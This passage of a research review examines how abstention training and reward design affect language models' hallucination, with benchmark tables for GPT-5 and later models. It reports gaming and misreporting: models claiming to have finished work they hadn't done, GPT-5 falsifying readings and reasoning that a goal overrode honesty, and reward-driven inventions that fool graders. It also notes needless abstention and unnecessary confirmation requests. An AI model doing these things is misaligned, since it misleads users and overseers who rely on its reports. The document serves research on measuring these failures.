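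However, the models can't have learned the limits of their own knowledge from these responses, because nobody checked whether a model knew the answer before replacing that answer. They more likely learned which kinds of question usually call for abstention. This is more selective than a blanket habit, but it doesn't require a model to distinguish what it has memorized from what it hasn't. The share of questions on which the models correctly chose whether to abstain changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in all eight cases, because needless abstentions offset the gains.

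Luo and colleagues also trained a probe on separate questions to find a direction in the models' internal states that distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The influential examples scored higher along this direction than the average training example. But rewriting the highest-scoring examples did less to increase abstention, perhaps because many of them already had abstaining responses.

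### When the prompt offers a way out

The clearest sign of a habit would be a model that can answer a question but declines because the prompt suggests it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes this behavior in models that choose an "Unknown" option when they could have answered. It attributes the behavior to preference data that rewards abstention whether the model can't answer or takes the option because it seems safe.

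That work also measured the probability that each layer assigned to the word "Unknown" in different versions of Olmo 3 7B. The probability rose sharply in the later layers of the version with supervised instruction training, less sharply in the base model, and hardly at all in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Supervised training may therefore have strengthened a tendency the model already had from pretraining. The comparison covers only one model family and general assistant training, so it doesn't show how much of the effect of dedicated abstention training depends on the prompt.

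### The controls that most studies lack

The best-supported account is that fine-tuning teaches a model to decline in response to cues it can already detect, such as an unfamiliar name or a type of question that usually has no answer, and sets how strong those cues must be. This would produce sensible abstentions on most trivia questions, but also the Karpathy error, in which the model answers because it recognizes a name, even though it doesn't know the fact requested. The results do not fit the simpler explanations that training teaches a model what it knows or teaches only a habit of declining.

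A few controls would test this account more directly, and most training studies omit at least one of them:

- **The original model under the same prompt and at the same abstention rate.** Without this, researchers can't tell better choices from more frequent abstention. The Minecraft test of Abstain-R1 included the same-prompt comparison.
- **The same number of "I don't know" examples, placed at random.** Kang and colleagues included this comparison, whereas Cheng and colleagues' test of other models' labels didn't keep the number equal.
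- **Answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones.** GeoDe raised Qwen's abstention rate on questions about invented things to 94.5%, compared with 78.2% for R-Tuning, but the test had no similar questions about real things. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), which trains models to judge whether evidence is sufficient, measures false positives separately and set a requirement for them in advance.
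- **Several wordings and formats for each question.** A model that consults its knowledge should mostly decline the same questions whether or not the prompt mentions "I don't know".
- **Obscure facts about famous subjects, and well-known facts about obscure ones.** On most trivia questions, familiarity and knowledge go together. Only questions that separate them can show which one the model uses.
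- **Internal measurements before and after training, on the same questions.** If a probe separates known from unknown questions equally well both times but the model's abstentions improve, training has taught the model to use a signal it already had. If the probe improves too, training may have strengthened the signal itself.

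## What do developers of widely used models report?

Commercial models now give far fewer wrong answers than they did in early 2025, often while getting about as many right. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of the questions wrongly, down from 75% for the model it replaced, while its accuracy fell by only two points. On a test of expert knowledge, the best models in November 2025 gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the leading model gave about 13 right answers for every wrong one. But these figures compare finished products that differ in size, data and many stages of training, so they rarely show the effect of any single change in training.

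### Abstention in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that family of models, gives SimpleQA results without web access. The right and wrong answers are shares of all questions, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (its successor) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
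| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking (its successor) | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main (its successor) | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini's share of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of right answers was two points lower. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. More frequent abstention alone can't explain the difference. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it attempted as few as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would have been right on 12% of all questions and wrong on 36%. More than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were still wrong, so it remained a poor source of obscure facts without a search tool.

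This pair, which Kalai and colleagues chose as their example, is the most favorable in the table. The larger reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, declined only about 11% of the questions it didn't get right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The same reward for abstaining could produce such a gap, because a model that knows less will fall below any given confidence threshold on more questions, as the medical experiments with small models showed. But gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 42% of its attempts, so many of those attempts probably had a low chance of being right too.

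OpenAI says it aimed to train the models to browse effectively and to fabricate less when they rely on their own knowledge. It doesn't describe the rewards or examples it used for the second aim, and the table compares different models rather than one model with and without a particular kind of training. The result looks much like the gains from a three-way reward in the TruthRL experiments, but this doesn't confirm that such a reward caused it.

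Small shifts can also arise from unrelated work. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The difference may be mostly noise, since the original card reported 47% wrong answers for the default model in August.

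### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI is much more specific about a related problem. Its earlier reasoning models sometimes claimed to have finished work they hadn't done, or described material they had never received. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI built reinforcement learning tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

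- Coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access or hardware, or a task too large to finish.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed something important, such as a question about an image without the image.

Shi and colleagues used the same basic idea when they added unanswerable problems to mathematics training. Without such a reward, training encourages the model to make things up if a plausible invention can fool the grader.

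OpenAI then compared the trained model with o3. In the first three tests, the figure is the share of responses that a classifier marked as deceptive, which here includes inventing the contents of a missing image. In the last, it is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained:

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with every image removed | Deceptive | 87% | 9% |
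| Browsing tasks with broken tools | Deceptive | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Abstained correctly | 44% | 53% |

The first three improvements are very large, but those tests closely match the three kinds of training task. The model gained nine points on AbstentionBench, which is less like the training because it uses false premises, unknown answers and vague requests. It still gave a definite answer to nearly half of the questions that called for abstention. This fits the pattern in the research models, where learning one reason to abstain only partly helps with others.

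None of the four scores measures how often the model needlessly admits failure. A natural control for the first test would be to ask the same questions with the images included and count how often the model responds that they are missing.

OpenAI names the training change in this case but doesn't isolate its effect. Some of the improvement may come from gpt-5-thinking being more capable, or from other training against cheating and deception. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with a copy trained without the impossible tasks would separate these causes. Even so, a drop from 87% to 9% in the exact situation OpenAI trained for is hard to attribute entirely to other changes.

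*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a report on outside testing by Apollo Research, describes an exception in a test that required models to report readings. GPT-5 sometimes falsified them, while o3 was almost always honest. When asked for a refrigerator's temperature, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and made up its temperature. On average across Apollo's tests, o3 was still more deceptive than GPT-5. When the prompt gave GPT-5 a strongly worded goal, it often reasoned explicitly that the goal overrode its usual honesty, which is closer to lying than to a gap in knowledge. Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible doesn't necessarily prevent this.

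OpenAI has continued to run these deception tests on later models. For *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, it added two behaviors to the tests that it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

### Errors in ChatGPT's longer answers

SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time. For longer answers, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse, and had a language model with web access check each factual claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

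| Model | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per response, down from 1.1 for o3, but also made about 0.5 fewer correct claims. The balance was less favorable for gpt-5-main, which made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per response than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. Removing claims at random from GPT-4o's answers would have left its error rate at 12.9%, so gpt-5-main did more than write shorter answers. Shorter answers do, however, explain part of the drop in the share of responses with a major error.

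The checker isn't perfect. When people graded the same claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time, but OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The models could also browse, so the results reflect both their ability to find the right page and their ability to avoid making up information the page doesn't contain.

A separate test used LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. There gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. On SimpleQA without browsing, wrong answers fell only from 46% with o3 to 40% with gpt-5-thinking. A model can leave doubtful details out of a long answer, which would reduce errors on LongFact but not on SimpleQA, where each question asks for a particular fact. The long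 answers were checked by o3 itself, so errors it tends to miss could have affected the comparison.

### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI has since reported further large reductions, usually on its own tests. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* describes an August 2026 test on medical, legal and financial prompts that call for factual detail. Responses from the updated GPT-5.6 Sol were about 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those from GPT-5.5 Instant, and responses from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were about 62% less likely.

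A relative reduction doesn't show the absolute rates, which could have fallen from 50% of responses to 16%, or from 5% to 1.6%. The share of responses containing an error also depends heavily on their length. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, and an answer with five claims has a 23% chance. Cutting answers to a quarter of their length would therefore reduce responses with an error by 65%, almost all of the reported improvement, without making any claim more reliable. Nothing suggests that shorter answers explain OpenAI's result, but only a count of correct claims could rule that out.

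The most dramatic figures are for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work that OpenAI released on October 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls its factuality a significant step up from GPT-5.6 Terra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra, Claims To Be A Faster & Cheaper Model*, the error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmark fell from 53.6% for the old model to 16.7% for the new one when both used little reasoning, and the new model's rate was 4.3% at maximum effort. The newspaper does not report the denominator, the models' accuracy or whether they could search, so the fall could reflect more knowledge, more abstention, better use of the web or all three.

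In those figures, raising GPT-6.1 Terra's effort from low to maximum, without any further training, cut its error rate by 74%. That is slightly more than the 69% reduction from its predecessor when both ran at low effort. The same model can therefore look several times more reliable depending on a setting that users control. Comparisons of factual reliability between models should hold effort constant, as OpenAI's first comparison does.

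OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the two models' gains in factuality, coding and computer use to methods similar to those behind the larger GPT-6 Astra. That suggests the factuality gains came from training rather than size, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it rewarded abstention or calibrated confidence, or trained on better data.

### One test for every developer

AA-Omniscience compares models from different companies on the same questions. It tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. Its net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly.

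When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Scores have since risen steeply. Artificial Analysis published results for two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, and Artificial Analysis later added OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. In the table, the wrong answers and the last two columns follow from the published scores, as does Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy:

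| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers clearly right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

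Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Accuracy stayed almost the same while wrong answers fell by 18 points. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined questions at random until it gave only as many clear answers as 3.1 Pro, it would have been right on only about 45% of the questions. So 3.1 Pro must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, or learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it withheld. The scores alone don't show which happened, or what Google changed in training.

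Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice of the two only for users who think an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon's result also shows that a model can be cautious and still useful. Its accuracy is a few points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, on a harder set of questions, with about an eighth as many wrong answers.

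Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, which means that it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Per 100 questions, Argon gives at least ten fewer right answers than Carbon and at most two or three fewer wrong ones, so its extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a low rate. On the earlier version of the test, Jackson and colleagues recorded the lowest hallucination rate of all, 1%, for a model with only 1 billion parameters.

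News reports often misstate these figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, an impossible total of 142%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, credits Carbon with a figure close to Argon's.

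Memorizing published test answers explains little of the improvement in scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points, with no advantage on the public questions.

The test may also influence how developers train their models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the company's overall ranking of models: 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. With R as the share of right answers and H as the hallucination rate, replacing an abstention with an answer raises the ranking score only if the chance of being right exceeds

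1 ÷ (1 + 2(1 − R) − H)

This threshold is about 58% for Carbon, but would be zero if the ranking used accuracy alone. It is close to 100% for Fable, because a new right answer also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate without reducing the number of wrong answers in the numerator. Fable would therefore gain almost nothing in the ranking by answering more questions, even ones it is sure about, but it would gain by declining some that it now gets wrong.
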